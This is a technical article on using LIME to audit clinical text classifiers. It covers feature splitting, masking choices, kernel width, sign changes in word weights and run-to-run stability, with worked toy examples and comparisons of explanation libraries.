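# Auditing a Clinical Text Classifier with LIME: Perturbation Counts, Top Words and Run-to-Run Stability

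## What LIME does and why it is used on clinical notes

A clinical text classifier takes a written note about a patient and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It runs the classifier on many copies of the note, each with random words removed, fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities, and lists the words with the largest weights in that model.

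The type of clinical note and the classes it is sorted into depend on the task. When something goes wrong on a ward, staff file a free-text safety report, which must be given an event type so that it reaches the right analyst. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, trained classifiers to assign the seven most common event types to reports from the maternity units of one American hospital. The best classifier labelled 95 of 126 test reports correctly. Another common task is predicting length of stay. Jaotombo, Adorni and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the best trade-off between performance and interpretability*, used 30,764 hospital stays, about 7% of them unusually long, and trained a language model to identify the long ones from the discharge notes. Doctors write these notes at the end of a stay, so the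 classifier can use information from the whole course of treatment. Cancer registries have more reports to classify and many more classes. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used 1.04 million pathology reports to train and test a classifier that chooses, among other things, between 70 primary tumour sites and 599 tissue types.

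An auditor wants to know which words a classifier uses, which an accuracy figure does not show. Clinical notes are full of text that has little to do with the patient's condition. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) lists templates, section headers, repeated boilerplate, separators and local coding habits as signals that can correlate with an outcome in one hospital's records without reflecting the patient's physiology. A classifier that has learned these signals may do well on that hospital's test set and badly elsewhere. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) attributes the same kind of failure to templates and automatically imported data.

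LIME's word lists can show a classifier relying on relevant words or on noise. For one safety report correctly classified as medication, Chen and colleagues found "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses" at the top of the list. For another, correctly classified as equipment, the top words were "our", "handle" and "or". The difference is not always so clear. In the length-of-stay study by Jaotombo and colleagues, "tracheostomy" ranked high, which is reasonable, but so did the bare token "1". They found "1" among words such as "tablet" and "mg", and concluded that the classifier was probably using doses.

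### Where the method comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* partly to reveal when a classifier relies on artefacts in its data. One of their examples is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a sample prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new set of web pages on the same subjects. A version trained on posts with many of these words removed scored lower on held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. A hospital's note template could mislead a clinical classifier in much the same way.

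*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. Much of LIME's appeal is that it treats the classifier as a black box. An auditor only needs to send text and read the probabilities that come back, so the same procedure works on a decision tree, a large language model or a vendor's product with no published internals. The output is also in words that a clinician can read. In *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, which concerns reports of adverse events involving health information technology, LIME traced one false alarm mainly to the word "handpiece".

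LIME takes a lot of computing time because each explanation requires thousands of queries to the classifier. Dhaubhadel and colleagues had used LIME in earlier work on a few hundred pathology reports and found it very slow. They switched to a gradient-based method, which takes one or two seconds per report but requires access to the classifier's internals.

### One run in five steps

For example, an invented note reads "Denies chest pain. Had chest pain last week. Takes aspirin." A toy classifier, which ignores capitals and punctuation, returns a probability of 0.7 if at least one "chest pain" in the text does not have "denies" directly before it, and 0.1 otherwise. The full note gets 0.7 because of its second mention of chest pain.

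1. Split the note into words. By default the software splits at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore. The invented note has ten words, eight of them distinct. Under the default setting each distinct word is one feature, so d = 8 and the two occurrences of "chest" share a weight.

2. Make n perturbed notes. For each one, LIME draws a random number of words to remove, anywhere from one to all d, and then draws which words go. Removing "chest" and "week" leaves "Denies pain. Had pain last. Takes aspirin." LIME records each perturbed note as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word kept and zero for each word removed.

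3. Query the classifier. The copy above no longer contains "chest pain", so it gets 0.1. A copy that lacks only "aspirin" gets 0.7, and so does a copy that lacks only "Denies".

4. Weight each answer by closeness to the original. With eight distinct words and the default kernel width, a copy that has lost one word counts at about 0.97 of full weight, and a copy that has lost six counts at about 0.14.

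5. Fit the surrogate and print the top k words. With the default settings and a very large number of perturbed notes, "chest" and "pain" each receive a weight of about 0.39. The other six words, "Denies" among them, come out within 0.01 of zero.

The weight of 0.39 for "chest" is smaller than the effect of deleting the word from the full note, which lowers the classifier's probability by 0.6, from 0.7 to 0.1. This is because the classifier needs both "chest" and "pain", and many of the perturbed notes lack "pain", so "chest" makes no difference in them. A linear model has only one weight per word, so it has to average over these cases. It also predicts 0.62 for the full note, slightly below the classifier's 0.7. A word's weight therefore summarises its effect across the perturbed notes, and can differ a good deal from the effect of removing the word from the original note.

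Splitting real notes into words causes further problems. "Chronic kidney disease" becomes three separate features, and a dose of 2.5 becomes a "2" and a "5". A run of underscores counts as a word, which matters for MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records in which underscores replace identifying details. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a length-of-stay classifier for discharge summaries from this database, and underscores were among the tokens that appeared most often in the top ten.

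### The objective behind the steps

Ribeiro and colleagues state the aim of the procedure as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the note, and f(x) is the probability that the classifier f gives to the class under study. G is the family of candidate surrogates, in this case linear models, and g is one of them. The function πₓ measures how close a perturbed note is to x. L is the local loss, which measures how poorly g approximates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty on the complexity of g. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracketed expression smallest, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

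For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed notes. Each z is the text of one perturbed note, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros that marks which words are present. LIME runs the classifier on z but fits the surrogate to z′, so a readable linear model can approximate a classifier whose own inputs are unreadable.

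For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to zero if the surrogate uses no more than K words and to infinity otherwise, which makes it a hard cap. This K is the k in "top k words". Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *LIME* that in practice the software minimises only the loss, and the user chooses the number of words. Raising k may let the surrogate follow the classifier more closely, but it makes the list harder to read.

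LIME's objective does not guarantee that the surrogate will imitate the classifier well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed notes and showing it to the user.

### Statistical terms and default settings

LIME needs a probability from the classifier because a probability can shift slightly while the predicted label stays the same. Linear regression finds an intercept and one weight per word so that, for each perturbed note, the intercept plus the weights of the words present is as close as possible to the classifier's probability. This fitted regression is called the surrogate. The software uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error and so pulls the weights towards zero. The usual measure of the surrogate's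 fit is weighted R², the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces, with more weight on perturbed notes that are closer to the original. A value of 1 means a perfect match. A random seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same seed produces the same perturbed notes.

The ridge penalty is normally too small to matter. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that its weight, λ, is 1 by default. They drop it from their analysis because the error term grows with the number of perturbed copies, n, while the penalty grows only with the number of distinct words, d. Their documents had a few dozen distinct words, and they used 5,000 perturbed copies. A long discharge summary can have several hundred distinct words, which makes the penalty larger relative to the error term.

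The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults for text:

| Setting | Name in the software | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation count, n | num_samples | 5,000 |
| Words reported, k | num_features | 10 |
| Kernel width | kernel_width | 25 |
| Distance between notes | distance_metric | cosine |
| Whole-word features | bow | True |
| Random seed | random_state | None (not fixed) |

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two rows of ones and zeros, which for LIME's perturbed notes depends only on the fraction of words removed. The defaults don't change with the length of the note, so a three-sentence incident report and a thousand-word discharge summary both get 5,000 perturbed notes and a list of ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 perturbed samples in their simulated experiments, which were on product reviews. Because the software doesn't fix a random seed, two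 runs on the same note will usually draw different perturbed notes and return somewhat different weights.

### Three questions for the auditor

How much those weights differ affects whether a second run, with only the seed changed, would give the same words. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that distant samples count for little. Molnar has found that repeating the sampling can change the explanation, and he considers instability one of LIME's really big problems. Miok and colleagues list it among the obstacles to clinical use. An auditor can check how stable the explanation for a given note is by running LIME several times.

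LIME can return the same list of words on every run and still misdescribe the classifier, because the surrogate may imitate the classifier poorly in the same way each time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on simple classifiers built to use at most ten words per review, so they knew in advance which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for short reviews and simple classifiers, but only weak evidence for a transformer that classifies discharge summaries, where nobody knows in advance which words matter to the model.

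Another question is whether the words are clinically meaningful. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, how well an explanation describes the model's inner workings, from plausibility, how well a human understands it. It warns that rationales written by experts can be plausible without being faithful. Mu and Chen doubt that highlighted words are enough, because highlighting marks a place in the text without showing what concept the classifier has formed from it.

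Published work often treats these questions as one. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that only 16 reported any explanation method. It cautions that using LIME or SHAP, another method for scoring input features, does not by itself establish that the explanations are meaningful, stable or useful.

Finding the meaningless word "Posting" at the top of the newsgroup classifier's list was a success for the audit, because the classifier did depend on it. A list of plausible medical terms that the classifier hardly uses would be worse, since nobody would have a reason to look further. When "our" and "or" head the list for a safety report, the cause may be an unlucky draw of perturbed notes, a surrogate that fits badly, or a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The auditor can conclude that the classifier is at fault only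 after ruling out the other two causes.

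## One weight per word or one per occurrence

An auditor setting up LIME first has to decide what counts as one feature. In a discharge summary, the word "pain" may occur a dozen times, sometimes as a complaint and sometimes in a denial. LIME can give all the occurrences a single weight or give each its own. The bow setting, short for "bag of words", controls this. A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order.

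With bow=True, the default, each distinct word is a feature. When LIME draws a word for removal, it deletes every occurrence and leaves the surrounding spaces and punctuation in place. LIME's source code matches words exactly, so "Pain" at the start of a sentence and "pain" in the middle of one are separate features. Mardaoui and Garreau give the example of a document that contains "good" ten times. Drawing "good" deletes all ten occurrences, but LIME's distance measure counts only one word removed.

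With bow=False, each occurrence of a word is a separate feature. When LIME removes an occurrence, it leaves a placeholder so that the other words keep their positions. According to LIME's documentation, a word can then be "important the first time it appears and unimportant the second", and this setting should be used only if the classifier takes word order into account in some way. Transformers do, so most current clinical text classifiers meet this condition. The setting also increases d, so LIME needs more perturbed notes.

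By default, the printed list does not show which occurrence each weight belongs to, so "chest" may appear twice. Calling `as_list(positions=True)` adds the position of each word's first character. In the invented note about chest pain, the two entries become "chest_7" and "chest_23".

### The invented note under both settings

For the note "Denies chest pain. Had chest pain last week. Takes aspirin.", the toy classifier returns a probability of 0.7 if at least one undenied "chest pain" remains, and 0.1 otherwise. The weights are easy to calculate by hand if the perturbed copies of the note include every combination of kept and removed words once and all count equally. A word's weight is then the average probability over the copies that keep it, minus the average over the copies that lack it.

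Under the whole-word setting there are 256 combinations. Of the copies that keep "chest", half also keep "pain" and score 0.7, and the other half score 0.1, so the average is 0.4. Copies without "chest" always score 0.1. The weight of "chest" is therefore 0.30, and so is the weight of "pain". "Denies" gets a weight of exactly zero because any copy that contains "chest pain" also contains the second mention, which is not negated, so removing "denies" never changes the score.

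With a separate feature for each occurrence, there are 1,024 combinations, and "Denies" starts to affect the probability. Its presence lowers the probability by 0.6 when the first "chest pain" is intact and the second is not, which is the case in 3 of every 16 combinations of those four words. Its weight is therefore −0.6 × 3/16, or about −0.11.

| Word | Whole-word, deleted (d = 8) | In context, masked (d = 10) | In context, deleted (d = 10) |
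|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| First "chest" | 0.30 (shared) | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| First "pain" | 0.30 (shared) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Second "chest" | 0.30 (shared) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Second "pain" | 0.30 (shared) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Every other word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Using LIME's own sampling and default kernel width changes the weights but not their pattern. With very many perturbed notes and masking in context, the second "chest" and "pain" get about 0.34 each, the first "chest" and "pain" about 0.07 each, and "Denies" about −0.13.

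The default setting therefore hides the negation completely in this note, but if the text were only "Denies chest pain", whole-word deletion would give "Denies" a clear negative weight. The problem arises when the same symptom appears elsewhere without a denial. This is common in discharge summaries, where the history, examination and plan often mention the same complaint.

The positive weights on the first "chest" and "pain" come from copies in which LIME masked "Denies" and so turned the denied symptom into a reported one. They do not mean that the classifier overlooked the denial. The weight of "Denies" differs from the effect of deleting only that word, which is zero here.

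Separate weights also have a drawback, because they can understate the importance of a repeated word. Suppose a classifier returns 0.7 if "sepsis" appears anywhere and 0.1 otherwise, and a note mentions sepsis five times. If all combinations of masked and unmasked words count equally, the whole-word weight is 0.60. Each separate occurrence gets only about 0.04, because masking it changes the output only when the other four are also masked, which happens in 1 combination in 16. Clinicians often copy text forward from earlier notes, so it is worth running both settings. An auditor who runs only the in-context setting could miss the word that the classifier depends on most.

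### What takes the place of a removed word

The last column of the table shows what happens when LIME deletes single occurrences instead of masking them, which an auditor can set up with bow=False and an empty mask_string. Deletion brings together words that were apart in the note. If LIME deletes the first "chest", the first "pain" and "Had", the remaining words run "Denies chest pain last week", and the toy classifier returns 0.1 for a denial the doctor never wrote. Partly for this reason, "Denies" has a larger negative weight under deletion, and the two words of each mention no longer have equal weights.

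Masking avoids such accidental sentences, but the classifier still has to process the placeholder. LIME's default is UNKWORDZ, which no clinician writes. A transformer's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model takes as input, splits an unfamiliar string into smaller fragments from its vocabulary. Several meaningless fragments then replace each masked word and make the note longer. If UNKWORDZ becomes four fragments, masking 100 single-token words adds 300 tokens, and the end of a long note may fall outside the model's input limit.

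The usual remedy is to set mask_string to the model's mask token, the symbol that replaced hidden words while the model learned to fill in gaps. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (2026) does this. SHAP uses the tokenizer's mask token by default when it masks text, and it can also merge a run of masked tokens into one. The token has to reach the tokenizer intact, but a pipeline that first strips punctuation or lowercases the note may turn it into ordinary text. Many generative language models have no mask token, so the auditor has to choose a neutral string or go back to deletion.

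Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically why the choice matters. They studied a small transformer with a single layer and modelled LIME as replacing every occurrence of a drawn word with an unknown-word token. This combines whole-word features with masking, so it matches neither of the package's two settings exactly. For a model with one attention head and a long text in which no word repeats, the weight of word j is approximately

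βⱼ ≈ (3/2) · W · (α v − αₕ vₕ)

Here v is the vector that the model computes for the word, α is the attention it gives that word, and W is the final layer, which turns vectors into a score. αₕ and vₕ are the same quantities for the replacement token in the same position. A word's weight therefore measures how its contribution differs from that of the replacement. If the two contributions are similar, the weight is near zero, even when the word contributes a good deal to the score. For this reason, Lopardo and colleagues call for a careful choice of replacement token. The formula closely matched LIME's actual output on their model. Clinical transformers have many layers, so the formula can show what can go wrong with their weights but can't be used to calculate them.

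### Where one feature ends and the next begins

The third relevant setting, split_expression, determines where LIME cuts the note. Its default, written \W+, breaks up clinical abbreviations and measurements as well as phrases:

| Text in the note | Features under the default | Features under the custom splitter below |
|---|---|---|
| CK-MB (a heart enzyme) | CK, MB | CK-MB |
| 1.5 mg | 1, 5, mg | 1.5, mg |
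| b.i.d. (twice a day) | b, i, d | b.i.d |
| w/o fever | w, o, fever | w/o, fever |
| chronic kidney disease | chronic, kidney, disease | chronic kidney disease |

Whole-word features make the damage worse because fragments from unrelated expressions share a weight. The "5" is the same feature in "1.5 mg", "5 days" and a temperature of 38.5. The "o" is the same feature in "w/o" (without) and "c/o" (complains of), so a high weight on it could reflect either an absent symptom or a reported one.

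The setting accepts a regular expression that describes the separators. Splitting only at white space would keep "CK-MB" and "1.5" whole, but "pain" and "pain." would become different features. A function that returns a list of tokens gives more control:

```python
import re
phrases = r"\b(?:chronic\s+kidney\s+disease|chest\s+pain)\b"
token = re.compile(phrases + r"|\w+(?:[./-]\w+)*", re.IGNORECASE)

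explainer = LimeTextExplainer(
    split_expression=token.findall,
    bow=False,
    mask_string=tokenizer.mask_token)
```

The pattern matches the listed phrases first, then words, including words joined by a full stop, slash or hyphen. The \s+ between the words of a phrase allows for line breaks, which often fall mid-phrase in exported notes. The function must return the tokens in order and exactly as they appear in the note. If it corrects spelling or changes capitals, LIME cannot find the token in the text and stops with an error.

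A linear surrogate also fits better with phrases than with single words when the words matter only together, as in the invented note. If the splitter keeps "chest pain" whole and LIME masks each mention separately, with all combinations again counting equally, the second mention gets a weight of 0.45, the first 0.15 and "Denies" −0.15. The surrogate's R² rises from 0.54 to 0.73.

However, a good fit does not guarantee that the features are right. With "chest pain" as a whole-word feature, the phrase gets 0.60 and the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs with an R² of 1, but "denies" still gets zero. The surrogate can only be tested against the perturbed notes, and under this setting LIME never makes a copy in which the denial would affect the classifier's output.

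### Tools that change the defaults

Many auditors run LIME through another library, and these libraries differ in how they define features and masks. ferret, a Python toolkit for explaining transformers, sets bow=False and uses the model's own tokens as features, so a long drug name can become several features. It replaces UNKWORDZ with the model's mask token before querying the classifier. ferret supports only masking, although removing tokens gives different results, according to a comment in its code. LIME can also mask the special markers at the start and end of the input, and many classifiers rely on one of these markers for their prediction. ferret sets the markers' weights to zero afterwards, which hides them from the list but does not undo their effect on the perturbed notes.

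DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* also sets bow=False by default. The user must supply a tokenizer, which overrides any split_expression. A tokenizer that adds marks to word fragments, as BERT's does, can therefore trigger the error about tokens missing from the text. The tokenizer is supposed to have a mask token, but DIANNA does not pass that token to LIME, so the placeholder remains UNKWORDZ unless the user sets mask_string.

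Interpreto, another library for explaining language models, uses words as features by default, but the user can choose tokens or sentences instead. According to its documentation page, *LIME*, it perturbs each feature with a probability of one half and makes only 100 perturbed texts. By default, it explains logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so a weight of 0.3 in Interpreto is not comparable with a weight of 0.3 from the original package.

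ELI5's version of LIME separates two decisions that bow combines. One setting determines whether the sampler removes all occurrences of a word together, and another determines which features the surrogate can use. By default, these features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "denies chest" can have its own weight. Setting position_dependent=True gives each occurrence its own feature. According to the documentation, this can make the explanation noisier and require more samples, and word pairs can give similar results in practice. The sampler deletes words by default but can replace them with a placeholder, and its group_size option removes neighbouring words together.

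Because of these differences, "we used LIME with default settings" is not enough information to reproduce an explanation. An audit record should include the library and its version, the splitting rule, the value of `bow`, the placeholder, and the perturbation count.

### Reducing the note to keywords

A more drastic way to get cleaner features is to shorten the note before explaining it. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues tried this in *TT-XAI* (2025) on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, many of them longer than 6,000 tokens. The task was to predict whether a patient's stay exceeded the median for the group. The RaKUn algorithm linked each word in a note to the one that followed it, then ranked words by how often they lay on the shortest paths between other words. It also joined high-ranking neighbours into phrases of two or three words. The top 512 keywords and phrases,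 strung together, became the new input.

Miok and colleagues trained the same type of transformer on the original summaries and on the keywords. With inputs limited to 512 tokens, the keyword version reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.767, compared with 0.665 for the original text. They attribute the improvement to removing redundant and irrelevant text. The input limit probably contributes too, because 512 tokens cover only a small part of a 6,000-token note, whereas the keywords can come from anywhere in it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the scores were 0.743 for the keywords and 0.690 for the original text, a gap smaller than the standard deviation across the five test folds.

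They restricted LIME to removing keywords and the terms found by Med7, a program that recognises drug names and related details, but left out dosages and frequencies. On 20 correctly classified long stays, they then removed the top-ranked words step by step and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A lower area means the probability fell faster. The area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME, a modest improvement on a small number of notes. Three medical specialists in the study also rated a language model's written reasoning, but their ratings are not evidence about LIME's word lists.

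Replacing a note with its keywords changes what LIME explains. If the hospital's classifier reads whole notes, its prediction for a list of keywords may differ a lot from its prediction for the patient. The toy classifier gives 0.1 to a note that reads "Denies chest pain", but 0.7 to the keyword "chest pain". Miok and colleagues acknowledge that keyword extraction can omit subtle context. They also set a minimum word length of three characters, which would exclude "no", the most common negation in clinical notes.

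Restricting only which words LIME removes is safer, because the classifier still reads the surrounding text. The original package can do this with a splitter that returns only the chosen phrases, since LIME never removes what lies between tokens. But words outside the list can't receive a weight, however much the classifier relies on them. A list of medical terms would have left out "Posting" in the newsgroup example, and it would leave out a template header in a discharge summary. A restricted run can help an auditor compare clinical terms with one another, but the auditor needs a run over the whole note to find out whether the classifier uses anything else.

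## How far the perturbed notes stray from the original

LIME makes each perturbed copy of a note by removing between 1 and d words, where d is the number of distinct words in the note, and every number of removals is equally likely. In a discharge summary with 400 distinct words, a copy is as likely to lose 397 of them as 3. The average copy loses (d + 1)/2 words, or just over half.

Other packages sample differently. Interpreto, for example, removes each word with probability one half, so about 96% of the copies of a 400-word text lose between 180 and 220 words, and practically none stays close to the original text. The original LIME package produces copies ranging from nearly intact to nearly empty, and gives more weight to the nearly intact ones.

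### The kernel

If LIME has removed a fraction t of the features, the perturbed note gets this weight:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The term 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, and ν is the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the software multiplies the distance by 100, so the default kernel_width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. For example, a copy missing 75% of its words has a distance of 1 − √0.25 = 0.5. The exponent is then −0.25/0.125 = −2, and the weight is 0.14.

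| Share of words removed | ν = 0.1 (10 in the code) | ν = 0.25 (25, the default) | ν = 0.5 (50 in the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Average share removed, after weighting | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| Effective sample size for n = 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 4,600 |

The last two rows apply to long notes. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted notes that would carry the same information. At the default width, 5,000 queries to the classifier provide about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted notes would.

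Even after weighting, the average perturbed note is missing about 30% of the original's words. Perturbed notes missing more than a quarter of the words account for just over half of the total weight, and those missing less than a tenth account for only a fifth.

The kernel setting does not carry over between LIME and ELI5. By default, ELI5 uses the cosine similarity as the weight, so a copy that has lost 75% of its words gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.14. ELI5's optional width setting, rbf_sigma, works on the unscaled distance, and at 1.0 distance already has almost no effect. An auditor who copied LIME's width of 25 into ELI5 would therefore give all the copies nearly equal weight.

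### What a "local" copy looks like

An invented note with 20 distinct words reads: "Admitted with worsening breathlessness but no fever. Chest film clear, so antibiotics stopped and furosemide increased. Discharged home on Friday." One copy with six words removed, the typical 30%, reads: "Admitted worsening breathlessness but fever. Chest clear, antibiotics and furosemide increased. Discharged home on." In this copy, the patient has a fever, and the doctors have increased the antibiotics instead of stopping them. The copy gets a weight of 0.81.

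Also removing "Admitted", "but", "clear" and "home" leaves "worsening breathlessness fever. Chest, antibiotics and furosemide increased. Discharged on." No clinician would write this, and the classifier's training data is unlikely to have included anything like it, but LIME still gives it half of full weight.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that a classifier trained on natural text gives unreliable predictions on such fragments, which adds noise to the surrogate. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) likewise warns that explanations built on randomly cut text may misrepresent the classifier. When only a few words are cut, the problem is probably milder for clinical notes than for film reviews, because clinicians often leave out small words themselves, but this doesn't help with copies that have lost half their content.

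*LIME-LLM* uses a language model to write fluent variants instead of deleting words. For clinical notes, the explanation would then depend on a second model, and the auditor would have to check that each rewrite changed only what it was supposed to.

Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, is more favourable and calls LIME's sampling for text "already very local". Kopper is comparing it with LIME for tables of numbers, which samples from the whole range of the training data. A perturbed note is local in its vocabulary because it contains only words from the original note, but it can still be far from the original if many of those words have been removed.

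### What the weights converge to

As the perturbation count grows, the weights settle on fixed values, and Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for them. These limiting weights depend only on the classifier, the note and LIME's settings. The formula is long, but it simplifies when the note has many distinct words and the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

βⱼ ≈ 3 · ( E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σₖ E[f | word k present] )

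Here βⱼ is the limiting weight of word j, f is the classifier's probability, and E[f | word j present] is the average of f over the perturbed notes that contain word j. The sum runs over all d words. The weight of a word is therefore three times the difference between the classifier's average output when that word is present and the mean of such averages across all words.

To see where the 3 comes from, suppose a classifier returns 1 if the text contains "sepsis" and 0 otherwise, so that "sepsis" should get a weight of 1. The average output is 1 when "sepsis" is present. When some other given word is present, the average is 2/3, because a copy that kept that word is more likely to have had few words removed, and so to have kept "sepsis" too. Tripling the difference of 1/3 gives "sepsis" a weight of 1. For every other word, the difference is approximately 2/3 minus 2/3, so the weight is approximately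 zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau assume that the surrogate uses every word in the note. The software normally selects the top k words and refits the surrogate to those alone, so the printed weights can differ from the theoretical ones even when n is very large.

### A weight that changes sign

The limiting weights are averages over copies of the text with words removed, so they depend on how much each copy counts, which the kernel width ν controls. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in a restaurant review against the kernel width. The weight was negative near ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2. An auditor would therefore report that "came" raised the prediction at the default width of 0.25 but lowered it at 0.1.

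An invented clinical example shows how this can happen. A long note says that the staff weaned the patient off oxygen. A toy classifier estimates the probability of a long stay. It returns 0.1 if the text contains both "weaned" and "oxygen", 0.8 if it contains "oxygen" without "weaned", and 0.3 if "oxygen" is missing. The full note gets 0.1. Deleting "oxygen" alone raises this to 0.3, so in the note as written the word lowers the probability by 0.2. The exact formula gives these limiting weights:

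| Kernel width ν | "oxygen" | "weaned" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 0.25 (default) | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | +0.12 | −0.38 |

With the narrow kernel, most of the copies with non-negligible weight still contain "weaned", and in those copies "oxygen" lowers the probability. In copies without "weaned", "oxygen" raises the probability by 0.5. At the default width, enough of the copies with non-negligible weight lack "weaned" that LIME reports a positive weight for "oxygen", even though the word lowers the prediction in the actual note.

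Using more perturbed notes cannot fix this. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights converge as the number of perturbed notes grows, but the limits depend on the kernel width. With a million perturbed notes, the default width would give "oxygen" a weight of +0.06 with every seed, even though the sign is wrong.

The width does not always matter this much. Mardaoui and Garreau also ran LIME 100 times at each of the widths 0.05 and 0.35 on a small decision tree that looked for "food", or for "about" and "Everything" together. The weights changed slightly and their order stayed the same, though the runs varied more at the narrow width. This tree is an easy case because adding any of its three words never lowers the output. A sign change requires a word whose effect reverses depending on the rest of the text. Clinical language has many such words, since "weaned", "denies", "resolved" and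 "ruled out" all reverse the meaning of the words around them.

It is unclear how often LIME's coefficients change sign for real clinical classifiers. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured sign changes on a table of 1,000 German credit applications with 20 features. They trained a random forest and computed LIME's coefficients for the held-out applications. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these changes may not be due to the width, because coefficients near zero can also flip between two runs at the same width. LIME also samples tables differently from text, so the result shows that sign changes can be common but does not predict how often they occur in clinical notes.

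### Attempts to choose the width in a principled way

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *Green LIME* (2025) describes how to choose it as still under discussion, and a reasonable choice as difficult or impossible when the shape of the classifier's response is unknown.

Narrow and wide kernels fail in different ways. Kopper simulated data in which one feature affected the outcome only over part of its range, and fitted 100 LIME models at each of many widths. At widths below about 0.1 on that data's scale, the coefficients varied wildly between runs. Above about 0.7 they were stable, but LIME returned the feature's average effect over the whole range and missed its effect at the point being explained. Kopper therefore suggests using the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. When he tried this on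 a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals, there were many days for which he could not find a width that made the explanation both stable and local.

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) let the user choose a minimum surrogate fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and use a search algorithm to look for the largest kernel width that still achieves it. They reason that a wider kernel makes the explanation more stable but lowers the fit, so the largest acceptable width gives the most stability for the chosen fit. They tested the method on a one-dimensional toy dataset and on a model that predicted the risk of death from 79 clinical measurements of 14,407 people. For the second dataset, they showed explanations for two individuals, and each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop.

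They did not test OptiLIME on text, and there is reason to doubt that it would transfer directly. Their argument that the fit falls as the kernel widens assumes that the model's output changes smoothly around the case, but deleting a word is an abrupt change. A surrogate for a transformer may not reach an R² of 0.9 at any useful width. A good fit can also mislead. ELI5's documentation page, *LIME*, warns that a high score may only mean that the perturbed texts are too easy, or that the neighbourhood is "too small to be interesting". In the earlier example of the denied chest pain, the surrogate with one feature for the whole phrase had a perfect R² but gave "denies" no weight.

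*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) changes the sampling instead. LIME for images removes patches of the picture, and its default kernel is so narrow that a copy missing one of 20 patches gets a weight of about one ten-millionth. Nearly all the queries are wasted, and the ridge penalty pulls the explanation's coefficients towards zero. One version of GLIME, GLIME-BINOMIAL, draws copies that are already close to the original and weights them equally. It converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples.

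This diagnosis does not fit LIME's default for text, where a copy missing one word out of 20 has a weight of 0.99. Tan and colleagues mainly used photographs, but they ran one test on text, with a small transformer and 100 film reviews. GLIME-BINOMIAL's explanations were more consistent across seeds than LIME's at every kernel width they tried, and the gap was largest at narrow widths. LIME's R² was almost zero at a width of 0.25, which suggests they used the image kernel for the reviews too, because the text kernel at 0.25 is much wider.

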